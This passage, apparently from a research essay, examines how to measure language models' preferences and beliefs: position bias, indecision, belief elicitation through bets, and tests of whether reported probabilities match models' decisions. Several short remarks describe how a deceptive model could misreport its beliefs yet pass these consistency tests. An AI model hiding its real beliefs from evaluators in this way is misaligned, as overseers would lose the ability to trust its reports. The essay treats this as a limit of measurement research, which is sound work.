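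The better fit is weaker evidence than claimed. Without averaging, an "always A" answer counts as a firm preference for whichever outcome came first. Removing these false preferences, whatever their cause, should improve the predictions. The better fit shows that the model has no strong preference in these pairs, but not that the two outcomes are equally good for it.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) describes position bias as a bonus that raises an option's underlying score. Suppose the car is worth $3,400 to GPT-4o, the bonus for being option A is worth $500, and there is little noise. The model would then answer "A" in both orders for any sum between $2,900 and $3,900. These assumptions fit all the published answers about the car, yet under them the model would definitely prefer the car to $3,000.

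A large position bonus also makes averaged choice shares misleading. Suppose a model prefers X by a logit gap of 1, which would give X a 73% share without any position bias. If being option A adds 3 to an outcome's logit, X's share is 98% when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. Averaging the logit gaps (4 and −2) instead of the shares recovers the original gap of 1. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* warns that a single average over the two orders works only when the model is sufficiently certain of its choice.

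In their portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster measured how often seven open-weight models chose the same position after the order of the two portfolios was swapped. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that involved a trade-off, and in 42% of pairs that the fitted utilities rated as equal. Both explanations predict this pattern, because position matters most when the difference in content is small.

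The size of the lean is more informative, because a fixed bonus should be about the same for identical portfolios as for different ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit gap is small in both cases, about 0.33 for identical portfolios and 0.17 on average for the different portfolios used to estimate its utilities. For Gemma 4 31B, the published scores imply a gap of more than 10 for identical portfolios and an average of about 0.6 for different ones. A fixed bonus can't explain that difference, but a special response to exact equality could. However, Gemma chose by position in only 36% of the pairs with equal fitted utility, so this response may require options that are identical or nearly so, unlike a car and $3,000.

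Other results fit poorly with a stable signal of neutrality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses models' choices between pairs of texts, such as product descriptions and film summaries. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time and then 49%. Buchanan and Foster found that average position bias grew in all four models they allowed to reason first, whereas we might expect reasoning to reduce it if "always A" were only a way of coping with a one-letter answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of position was equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points of return without reasoning and about 14 with it. These are small or old models, so newer ones may behave differently.

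### What a test at $3,100 would add

A researcher could test these explanations with a smaller step by asking GPT-4o to choose between the car and $3,100, and between $3,100 and $3,000. The second question checks whether the model counts the extra $100 as an improvement. If it does but still answers "A" in both orders when choosing between the car and $3,100, it wasn't exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000.

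Either a position bonus or incomplete preferences could explain that result. To separate them, the researcher could raise the sum in small steps and track the logit gap between the money and the car, averaged over both orders.

| | $3,000 or the car | $3,100 or the car | Averaged logit gap as the sum rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference at $3,000 | "A" in both orders | the money in both orders | changes sign at $3,000 |
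| Precise preference with a large position bonus | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders | rises steadily through zero |
| Incomplete preferences | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders | stays near zero over a range of sums, then rises |

Buchanan and Foster's test of gradual improvement doesn't settle this, because it checked only whether the preferred portfolio changed at some point, not whether there was a flat stretch between the two preferences.

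Even a flat stretch wouldn't prove that the model has incomplete preferences. A model that treats any difference below some size as a tie would also produce one, but it should treat $3,100 and $3,000 as a tie too. Noise in comparing unlike things is harder to rule out. Under Shubatt and Yang's formula, a model might always choose $3,100 over $3,000, even though the extra $100 raises how often it chooses the money over the car only from 50% to 52%. Reliably detecting such a small change takes about 10,000 sampled answers at each price, so the test is more practical on an open-weight model.

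### Conflict and indifference

A near-tie can involve strong reasons on both sides or hardly any reasons at all. Flanigan and Si's *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* illustrates the first case with a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, and the second with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The paper calls the first case conflict and the second indifference.

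In this model, which describes human choosers, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family. The model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If s⁺ is the evidence for X and s⁻ the evidence for Y, then

valence = s⁺ + s⁻

decisiveness = s⁺ − s⁻

The person is indifferent if the valence is below a threshold. At or above that threshold, they are in conflict if the size of the decisiveness, whether positive or negative, is less than a set fraction of the valence. Otherwise they have a clear preference.

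Suppose the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25. With scores of 0.40 for X and 0.35 for Y, the valence is 0.75 and the decisiveness is 0.05, so the person is in conflict. With scores of 0.08 and 0.03, the decisiveness is again 0.05, but the valence is only 0.11, so the person is indifferent. An ordinary logit model uses only the gap of 0.05, so with a noise parameter of 0.1 it gives X a 62% share in both cases.

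"Indifference" here means that little is at stake, not that the options are exactly equal, so it can persist after a small improvement to one option, as conflict can. In the example, X's score has to rise by 0.14 to end the indifference and by about 0.18 to end the conflict. A $3,100 test would not tell the two states apart. Asking a model to rate the reasons for each option separately might distinguish them, if the ratings are meaningful.

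Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when researchers force undecided people to answer. Each simulated person had five priorities, and the researcher tried to infer how much weight they gave each one, assuming ordinary logit noise. When undecided, some people tossed a coin, some followed the most important priority that favoured one option, and some chose the candidate most similar to themselves. The inferred weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. In 38 of 40 simulations, people who fell back on their top priority appeared to care about it more than they actually did.

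These errors did little harm to typical decisions. A decision rule based on the inferred weights lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the available range of utility on average, and between 17% and 39% in the worst case. Forced answers can therefore be good enough to predict most choices but still distort our estimates of how much each consideration matters, which is what we want to know when we measure preference strength.

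### Letting the chooser report indecision

In the same simulations, the researcher usually needed fewer questions to learn people's weights when people could say they were undecided, even when the forced answers used for comparison followed the assumed noise exactly. A report of indecision is informative because it shows that the considerations nearly balance or that little is at stake. Forced answers did better only when indecision was extremely common. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference. But the simulated people reported their state accurately, apart from some noise, and the researcher usually knew how undecided they had to be before they would say so, and neither assumption is safe for language models.

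Mahajan and colleagues offer some evidence that models' neutral answers are informative. They ranked 16 values for each model twice, once by asking it directly which values it put first and once from its forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the direct questions allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Apparently, forcing the model to answer every direct question had obscured the preferences it could state decisively. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to produce a good ranking. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers when they built their rankings. Discarding such answers slowed learning considerably in Flanigan and Si's simulations.

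The order of the answers can affect whether a model reports indecision. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias that allowed it to abstain, and rotated the positions of the answers. On 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining solely because the positions changed. The overall abstention rate hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at that rate would have missed the switches.

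Models also make mistakes about indecision when there is a correct answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, descriptions of other agents' preferences and asked them questions that the descriptions sometimes left open. For example, suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to figs. We can't tell whether they would rather have an apple and a fig or a pear and a plum, because the first pair contains both the best item and the worst.

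Accuracy was much lower on the open questions than on matching questions with a definite answer, and close to zero in several settings. On comparisons between bundles like these, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it had only one item and the other had 20. Their answers rarely mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

On questions that required following a chain of preferences, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give a definite answer, or reject the question as badly specified, when no chain connected the two items. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight OSS-120B tended to stop searching too soon and report no answer when there was one. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini identify open questions but also led Claude to choose that option when the answer was available.

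These results concern preferences stated in the prompt, not the models' own, and newer models may do better. They still matter for how we interpret forced choices. Choosing by the single best item is close to one of the rules that undecided people followed in Flanigan and Si's study. If a model applied such a rule to its own conflicts, its answers would be decisive and consistent, and we could not detect the conflict from its choice shares.

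### Is there anything for the model to be unsure about?

Hosseini and colleagues could mark answers right or wrong because they had written the preferences themselves. Nobody has a similar list of a model's own preferences. A model can be unsure which outcome is better by its own standards only if its present answers could be wrong by those standards. A trial can settle whether a treatment works when Ben is unsure, but it is much less clear what could settle whether GPT-4o prefers the car to $3,000.

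One possible standard for what is better by a model's own lights is an evaluation inside the model. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that affects which task it chooses. An answer could in principle conflict with the evaluation that this direction carries, for instance because of position bias, and would then be a mistake. Such a mistake wouldn't show that the model was unsure. If the internal evaluations of two options are nearly equal, the model may just have a weak preference. For value uncertainty, we would also want evidence of competing considerations whose relative weight is unsettled.

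Another possible standard is the conclusion the model would reach after more reflection. Suppose a model splits 60/40 on the kidney case when it answers immediately, but nearly every run chooses the same patient after hearing the arguments on both sides, in whatever order. It would then be reasonable to say that the first answers reflected uncertainty about something. The agreement might only reflect what the model was trained to say at the end of a long discussion, although people's considered values also come from their upbringing. If the runs instead reach firm but opposite conclusions depending on which argument came first, reflection hasn't revealed a standard that already existed.

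There is a good case that no such standard exists for many split choices. Chang's point about taste can be used against value uncertainty. If a chooser's own judgement settles which option is better for them, they can't be ignorant of which is better. If a model's answers likewise settle what it prefers, a 60/40 split fully describes its preference. The answers also change with the character the model plays and the kind of text it is writing, and no character or context obviously represents the model's real values. Training on the writing of many people who disagree could produce such splits even if the model had no hidden standard.

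This argument proves less than it may seem to. Chang grants authority to someone whose judgement is working normally, and we would doubt a taster whose verdict depended on which cup was on the left. People also often form preferences only when asked, and we don't conclude that they have none. The conclusion need not be the same for every choice, either. If a model prefers saving a child to receiving a kayak whatever the order of the options, the context or the character it is playing, there is little reason to deny that it has a preference. The case that there is no further fact is strongest for close choices, where changing the order, context or character most easily reverses the model's answer.

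The two views imply different things about how a model should act. If it is unsure about a standard that reflection could reveal, it has a reason to give something up for time to think before choosing, just as Ben had a reason to pay for the trial result. If there is nothing to discover, more thinking may still produce a firm answer, but the model would lose nothing by its own standards by tossing a coin instead.

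## Can a model's beliefs be measured apart from its choices?

To find out how much of a split in a model's choices comes from factual uncertainty, a researcher first has to know what the model believes, but its choices depend on both its beliefs and its values.

### Bets and the value of a prize

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage inferred beliefs from bets. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between receiving $1 if some event S happens and $1 if it doesn't. If p is the chooser's belief in S, and v(S) and v(not-S) are the values of a dollar in the two cases, then

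p · v(S) = (1 − p) · v(not-S)

Suppose a chooser is indifferent between winning a dollar if S happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't, and let p be the probability the chooser assigns to S. If a dollar is worth the same either way, p is 1/2. If S is rain, and a dollar is worth twice as much in the rain because the chooser will need a taxi, then 2p = 1 − p and p is 1/3. The chooser makes the same choice in both cases, so we can infer the belief from the bet only if we already know how the value of a dollar depends on S. When that value varies, economists call the utility state-dependent. Ramsey called events that raise no such problem "ethically neutral".

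Offering more bets doesn't help. Let p(s) be the chooser's belief in state s and u(x, s) the utility of prize x in that state. For any other belief q that gives every state some probability,

q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x, s) = p(s) · u(x, s)

A chooser with belief q and the rescaled utility in the middle therefore makes the same choices as the original chooser. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls state-independent utility a tacit convention that the axioms of choice don't imply. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) make a related point with prizes in two currencies. Suppose S is a fall in the yen, so that a dollar buys 200 yen if S happens and 100 if it doesn't. Anyone indifferent between getting a dollar if S happens and getting a dollar if it doesn't is also indifferent between 200 yen if S and 100 yen if not-S. A researcher who assumes that dollars have a constant value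 will infer a belief of 1/2 in S, while one who assumes that yen do will infer 1/3.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, shows that some forms of state-dependence can be detected from a person's bets and others can't. He imagines a Mr Smith whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and who thinks each outcome equally likely. If he would become more cautious as a widower, x dollars might have a utility of √x if she died and x if she lived. He can bet on her death, or on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives. With a $100 prize he prefers the second bet, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. With a $9 prize he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 is more than 0.1 × 9. Since his preference between the bets changes with the size of the prize, a researcher can tell that it doesn't depend on his beliefs alone.

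If he would enjoy every dollar half as much after her death, his bets would still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and they would imply that he gives her a 2/3 chance of survival. If nothing would matter to him after her death, his bets would imply that he is certain she will live.

This matters if Mr Smith's wife wants his expert opinion before she agrees to the operation, though it doesn't affect predictions of his other bets. It would also matter to a researcher who used bets to measure a language model's belief about an outcome the model may care about, such as whether its developer will soon retire it.

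One solution Baccelli discusses, from Karni and Schmeidler, is to measure the values separately. Mr Smith ranks lotteries over combined outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed". Because every probability is stated, his own beliefs play no part, and his answers show what money is worth to him after each outcome of the operation. The researcher can then work out his beliefs from his ordinary bets. Economists find this uncomfortable because nobody really chooses between such lotteries. That is a smaller drawback with language models, since most of the choices researchers offer them are already hypothetical. But the calculation will be wrong if the model uses its own probabilities instead of the stated ones.

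### The proxy method

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes a way to measure beliefs without measuring the values. In its example, a man is paralysed, and a researcher wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. She would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery would be misleading evidence of her belief. He then enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a promising drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. The researcher elicits how likely she thinks it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Given that he recovers, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way.

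Suppose her answers are 0.80 and 0.40. If q is her overall belief that he will recover, the two answers have to average out to the known 50% chance of the drug:

0.80q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.50

So q is 0.25, which includes the possibility that the drug helps him. The researcher wants to measure her belief that he will recover given the placebo. The probability that he recovers and had the placebo is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and dividing by the 0.50 chance of the placebo gives 0.10.

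The method assumes that she doesn't care about the treatment once she knows the outcome, that she accepts the 50% figure, and that being told her husband had the placebo doesn't change her original belief. These assumptions are more plausible than the one they replace, that she doesn't care whether he recovers, but her choices can't verify them. The method also requires that she think recovery and treatment are related. Her two answers show whether she does, because if she didn't, they would be the same and any q would fit.

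Tsakas also gives a version that would be easier to use with a language model. The chooser is told that a doctor has predicted recovery and is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. The researcher asks how likely the doctor is to be an expert if the patient recovers, and how likely if the patient doesn't. A forecaster could replace the doctor for questions about an election or a company's decision. The inferred belief would be sensitive to noise in the answers, though. In the drug example, changing only the first answer from 0.80 to 0.75 raises the inferred belief from 10% to 14%, and changing only the second from 0.40 to 0.45 lowers it to about 6%.

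Paying people for accurate probabilities can give them a reason to misreport their beliefs. The usual payment rule subtracts a penalty based on the squared error of the report. This makes honesty the best policy if the person values each extra dollar equally and, as Tsakas shows, if a dollar is worth the same to them in every state. Someone who believes S has a probability of 1/3, and values money twice as much if S happens, maximizes expected utility by reporting 1/2.

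### Testing a reported probability

Researchers can't easily pay a language model, and don't know what it would value as payment. They can instead ask it for a probability without an incentive, then check whether the answer fits the model's choices. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (later retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*), Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive two conditions that a reported probability must meet if it is the real belief of an agent that noisily maximises expected utility. Their derivation doesn't assume particular utilities.

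The first condition is that the report contains all the information about the outcome that influences the action. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of illness to each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. If its diagnosis depends only on that 30% and on unrelated noise, it should diagnose illness at about the same rate in ill and healthy patients. If it diagnoses illness in 20 of the 30 ill patients but 14 of the 70 healthy ones, its diagnoses reflect information that is missing from its reports.

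The second condition concerns how choices change as the reported probability p rises. The utility gap between diagnosing illness (D) and declaring the patient healthy (H) is

gap(p) = p · [u(D, ill) − u(H, ill)] + (1 − p) · [u(D, healthy) − u(H, healthy)]

where u(D, ill) is the utility of diagnosing illness in an ill patient, and so on. This is a straight line in p, so the share of D relative to H should move in one direction throughout. We would expect it to rise. But because the test makes no assumption about what the model wants, a model that deliberately gave the wrong diagnosis would also pass.

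Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used specialist-built statistical models of fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. It gave its probability of the condition and its decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. This is an advantage over experiments with people, in which asking participants what they believe can change their later choices.

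To test the first condition, the researchers measured how much a model's action revealed about whether the patient was ill, beyond what the reported probability already showed. The action added some information in all 16 combinations of model and task. To estimate the size of this failure, they compared predictions of illness based on the report alone with predictions based on both the report and the action. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, though DeepSeek's result was also consistent with no improvement. The reduction was 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Among the tasks, heart disease had the largest average reduction across models, at 16%. Adjusting the reports to match the real frequency of illness didn't remove the failures, as we might expect, because such an adjustment can't restore information that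 a report left out.

For the second condition, they sorted the reports into five groups from lowest to highest and looked for a set of scores, one for each action, that would make the average score of the model's choices rise from each group to the next. This method allows for deferral as a third action. Choices clearly followed the reports in 9 of the 16 combinations and were compatible with a weaker version of the condition in 6 more. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed.

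The stronger models' reports were incomplete but still informative about their decisions. Newer models may do better, and failing a test doesn't always mean that a model is concealing or failing to use some of its information. One reported probability may capture only part of a latent belief, and random error in the report is enough to make the action informative beyond the report. The framework also assumes that a given mistake is equally bad for every patient. A model that treated missed disease as worse in elderly patients would diagnose them more often at the same reported risk. If elderly patients were also ill more often than its reports implied, the model would fail the first test partly because of its values. The first version of the paper describes repeating the test with each patient's recorded features held constant, which should help to rule this out.

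On the cases tested, a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable from one that sincerely holds the beliefs it reports. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass. They also show that the two conditions, in a general form that covers several actions, are all that anyone can test from such data without assumptions about utility.

A model could meet both conditions and still misreport its beliefs. Suppose it chooses between two diagnoses and always reports half the odds it acts on, so that a belief of 1/2 (odds of 1 to 1) becomes a report of 1/3 (1 to 2). Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief and rises with it, so both conditions hold. If the model considers a missed case and a false alarm equally bad, it will switch diagnosis at a belief of 1/2. A researcher who trusts its reports will see it switch at 1/3 and conclude that it considers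 a missed case twice as bad. This is the dollar problem again, and it affects any attempt to infer from reported beliefs how bad a model considers each error, including the follow-up study *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). Comparing the reports with real frequencies of illness wouldn't show whether the model reports the beliefs it acts on, because a model can sincerely hold an inaccurate belief.

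### Coherence tests

Another approach is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, as Yamin and colleagues did in one test. If a model assigns equal probability to a patient having high or low blood sugar, and estimates the risk of disease as 50% in the first case and 20% in the second, its overall estimate should be 35%. The models' estimates typically differed from this kind of average by much more than a standard statistical predictor's did, and the models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this consistency test.

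*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a more systematic set of tests based on representation theorems. According to these theorems, behaviour meets certain conditions if and only if some belief or utility function could explain it. A researcher can therefore test a model on invented problems without knowing the right answers, and a model that passes has met every requirement that this standard of rationality places on the data.

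The test for whether probabilities are coherent comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If a model gives rain a 60% probability and no rain 50%, it should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for one worth 50 cents if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays 55 cents and gets back 50 whether or not it rains. The largest guaranteed loss per dollar of the tickets' face value, here 5 cents, measures the incoherence, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

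A second test, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, does the same for preferences. The model spends a budget on goods at various prices, and the researcher looks for contradictions such as choosing X when Y was affordable and later choosing Y when X was cheaper. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 in four domains, though each problem had only two goods.

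The third test, from work by Echenique and Saito, covers beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it doesn't. Suppose rain tickets become more expensive relative to dry tickets, and the model buys more rain tickets and fewer dry ones. If the model has no taste for gambling, no single belief and utility function could explain this. The full test looks for longer chains of the same kind. In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied it to a language model.

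Andrews would count it as a violation if rewording a formal problem changed the model's answer. He suggests giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, within each set of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. He also turns each test into a continuous score that developers could use in training.

Andrews emphasises that coherence doesn't show that a model's beliefs are accurate or that its aims are good. A model that gave every elementary possibility the same probability would pass de Finetti's test even if it had no information about which were more likely. But coherence may be a useful sign of accuracy in practice, as Andrews cites evidence that language models with more consistent forecasts tend to forecast better.

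The joint test also cannot identify the belief behind a coherent set of choices. The chooser who gives rain a probability of 1/3 and values money twice as much in the rain buys the same tickets as one who gives it 1/2 and values money equally in both kinds of weather. Both pass, and the simplest fit assigns both a belief of 1/2. Echenique and Saito also have a version that allows state-dependent utility, which removes the mistaken assumption that money has a constant value. But by the rescaling argument above, any belief that gives both kinds of weather some probability would then fit the choices.

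A researcher could fit a belief to a model's ticket purchases, assuming that the prize is worth the same to the model in any weather, and compare it with the probability the model reports. In this example, an honest report would be 1/3 and the fitted belief would be 1/2, so the researcher would know that either the report or the assumption about the prize was wrong. Repeating the purchases with different prizes could help show which. A faulty report should produce the same mismatch for every prize, whereas a faulty assumption may produce different mismatches, because the weather may affect the value of each prize differently.

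### Is a stated probability just one more output?

A sceptic could object that a language model produces "30%" the way it produces any other text, and that a different prompt might have produced "50%". There is some evidence of this instability. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its answer probabilities drift at first, although it has received no new information. Yamin and colleagues compared their usual request for a probability with one that told the model they would score its accuracy by squared error. Llama 4 Scout's reported probabilities changed considerably. Those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed only about as much as they did between repeats of the same prompt, but the two prompts differed only mildly.

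The best reply is that a stated probability can measure a belief even though it is an output. In the blog post *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder, one of Yamin's co-authors, argues that it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if they let us predict what it will do across different situations, as they would for a roughly rational agent. On this view, a stated probability matters because of its connection to the model's other behaviour. Experimenters judge people's reported beliefs in much the same way, by how well they predict what people do. Wilder thinks the stronger models come close enough to meeting these conditions to be described as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks with one unknown fact and a few possible actions.

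This reply seems right but incomplete. It makes attributing a belief a matter of degree, and Wilder leaves open whether the belief belongs to the model itself, to the model with a particular prompt, or to a character it is playing. If a model reports a 30% risk when playing a cautious doctor and 50% when playing an anxious parent, each report may accurately describe how the model behaves in that role, or one of them may have little to do with what the model does.

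A researcher could collect both a probability and a decision under each prompt. If the model reports a higher probability of illness as the anxious parent and also diagnoses illness more often, the prompt may have changed the belief it acts on, or how bad it considers a missed case. If its reported probability rises by 20 points but its diagnoses stay the same, either the reported probability no longer matches the belief, or the belief also rose and a change in values offset the effect on its diagnoses.

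## What happens when beliefs are held fixed and the stakes change?

If a new prompt changes both a model's reported probabilities and its decisions, a researcher can't tell how much of the change in decisions came from the model's beliefs and how much from its values. A cleaner experiment keeps the evidence fixed and changes only the payoffs. If the model's belief stays the same, the researcher can infer it from how often the model chooses each option as the payoffs change.

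### Changing gains and losses separately

Suppose option X gains G units of utility with probability p and loses L units otherwise, while option Y is neutral, with a utility of 0. The expected gap in favour of X is

gap = pG − (1 − p)L

In Ben's choice between the clinics, p is 0.55 and G and L are both 10, so his gap is 1. Raising G by 2 adds 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 to the gap, and raising L by 2 subtracts 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. The ratio of these effects, 1.1 to 0.9, equals p/(1 − p), the odds Ben gives that the treatment will work. His belief is therefore 1.1/(1.1 + 0.9) = 0.55.

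A researcher observes choice shares rather than gaps, but under the logit formula the log odds of choosing X equal the gap divided by the noise parameter β. Each unit of G adds p/β to the log odds, and each unit of L subtracts (1 − p)/β. The ratio of these two effects is p/(1 − p), which doesn't depend on β. With Ben's β of 2.47, his share for X rises from 60% to 70% if G is raised to 12, and falls from 60% to 51% if L is raised to 12 instead. Someone like Ann, who is sure that X is slightly better, would respond to a larger gain but not to a larger loss, because she gives the loss no chance of happening.

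Scaling G and L together can't distinguish Ann from Ben. If the researcher multiplies both by k, Ben's expected gap grows from 1 to k. Ann's certain gap of 1 also grows to k if the researcher multiplies it by the same factor. At k = 10, both choose X 98% of the time. Telling a model that a decision is extremely important has the same weakness if it makes both kinds of mistake seem worse by the same factor.

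The ratio of the effects is also misleading if the noise is in the belief. Suppose Ben's belief varies between runs around an average of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and he always takes the better bet. Raising G to 12 lifts his share to 68%, and raising L to 12 lowers it to 51%. These changes are almost equal in size in log odds, so the ratio would imply a belief of 0.50. The ratio reflects the decision threshold, L/(G + L), instead of what Ben believes.

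A safer method is to change the payoffs in small steps until the chooser picks X half the time. With G at 10, Ben reaches that point when L is about 12.2, which puts the threshold at 0.55. The method works whether his answers are noisy or his belief varies symmetrically around its average. If he matched how often he picked X to his belief, he would ignore the payoffs and never reach that point.

### One belief and sixteen answers

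Smolin and Wilder varied the threshold in this way for nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used three domains, with 500 cases in each. The first was screening for chronic kidney disease. In the second, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

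The models gave 16 answers about each case. Three estimated how likely the event was: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five probability ranges. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions under conditions that Smolin and Wilder stated as a probability threshold, as how much worse one error would be than the other, or as a bet.

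To see why the three versions are equivalent, suppose that screening a healthy patient costs 1 and missing a sick one costs r. If the probability of disease is p, screening has an expected cost of 1 − p and not screening has an expected cost of pr. Screening is better when

pr > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1)

If a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test, testing is the better choice when the probability of illness is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, testing and not testing both have an expected loss of 2/3, counting a needless test as a loss of 1. More generally, if a missed case is r times as bad as a needless test, the threshold is the same as for a bet that wins r points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise.

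| Cost of a missed case, relative to a needless test | Equivalent bet | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | win 2 or lose 1 | 33.3% |
| 4 | win 4 or lose 1 | 20% |
| 9 | win 9 or lose 1 | 10% |
| 19 | win 19 or lose 1 | 5% |

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden belief per case, z, accounts for all 16 answers. The numerical probability reports set the scale of z. For each type of decision, the log odds of acting are a + b · log(z/(1 − z)), where a and b are fitted numbers. The language model's actual threshold is the belief at which it acts half the time.

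Smolin and Wilder inferred this single number from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse, using cases they had set aside. For strong models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a concordance index, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every pair of cases is ranked correctly. They accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

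Predictions for the strongest models also remained accurate when the framing or domain was missing from the statistical model's training data. For example, the statistical model could predict bets after training only on thresholds and error costs. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. This counts against the idea that much of the behaviour depends on some other opinion about each case, such as how much a particular patient's health matters.

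Researchers may not need all 16 answers to estimate the belief. For the best models, one numerical probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other available answers together. For weak models, that probability was a much poorer summary.

Weak models also didn't apply the specified payoffs consistently. Their fitted thresholds often differed from the instructed ones and changed when the same problem was framed differently. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this difference, so it isn't necessarily irrational. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds and showed little framing effect.

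For a strong model, changing the threshold is therefore a practical way to test whether a split comes from factual uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a patient a 38% chance of disease, follows the instructed thresholds on average, and has a slope b of 2. It will choose screening 60% of the time when the threshold is 1/3, 86% when it is 20%, and 27% when it is 50%. A model that splits 60/40 because it is answering at random will choose screening 60% of the time at all three thresholds.

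To locate a belief like Ben's 0.55, a researcher would need to add cases where the false alarm is the worse error, because the published thresholds are all at or below one third. In the main experiment, each model answered each prompt only once per case, so a fitted share of 60% means that the model acts in about 60% of cases with a similar inferred belief. It may not split 60/40 if it considers the same patient repeatedly.

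A separate experiment did sample the same cases repeatedly. For each of 30 cases per domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five pieces of reasoning and gave five probability estimates after each one, for a total of 750 estimates per model and domain. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half the variation in the estimates for a given case.

For each case, the researchers then took 20 pieces of reasoning and collected all 16 kinds of answer after each one. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Some of the variation therefore seems to come from changes in the belief the model acts on, not just from noise in the number it reports.

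This suggests that a researcher can hold a model's belief fixed more literally by saving one run's reasoning about the patient, as in the earlier test for probability matching, and attaching different payoffs to copies of that text. If separate runs reach different beliefs, the final answers should switch at a different threshold for each piece of reasoning.

### Inferring the costs behind a diagnosis

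A researcher who knows a model's belief can infer from its choices how much weight it gives each error. Yamin and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the four medical tasks and four model settings from their tests of reported probabilities. They again asked for probabilities and decisions separately, then looked for the error weights that best explained the decisions.

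If p is the reported probability, the expected costs are

diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) · c_FP

ruling it out: p · c_FN

deferring: c_defer

Suppose the cost of a false positive (c_FP) is 1, the cost of a false negative (c_FN) is 3 and the cost of deferring (c_defer) is 0.4. The best choice is then to rule out the disease when p is below about 13%, diagnose it when p is above 60%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues assumed logit noise around these expected costs. This noise has no natural unit, so they report only ratios, such as the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive.

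The researchers tested the fitted costs by calculating the best action in each case and checking how often the model took it. They also asked the models directly what costs they would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched. In the last three columns, the researchers refitted the costs after adding the information to the prompt.

| | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Its own probability supplied | Reference probability supplied | Costs specified |
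|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |
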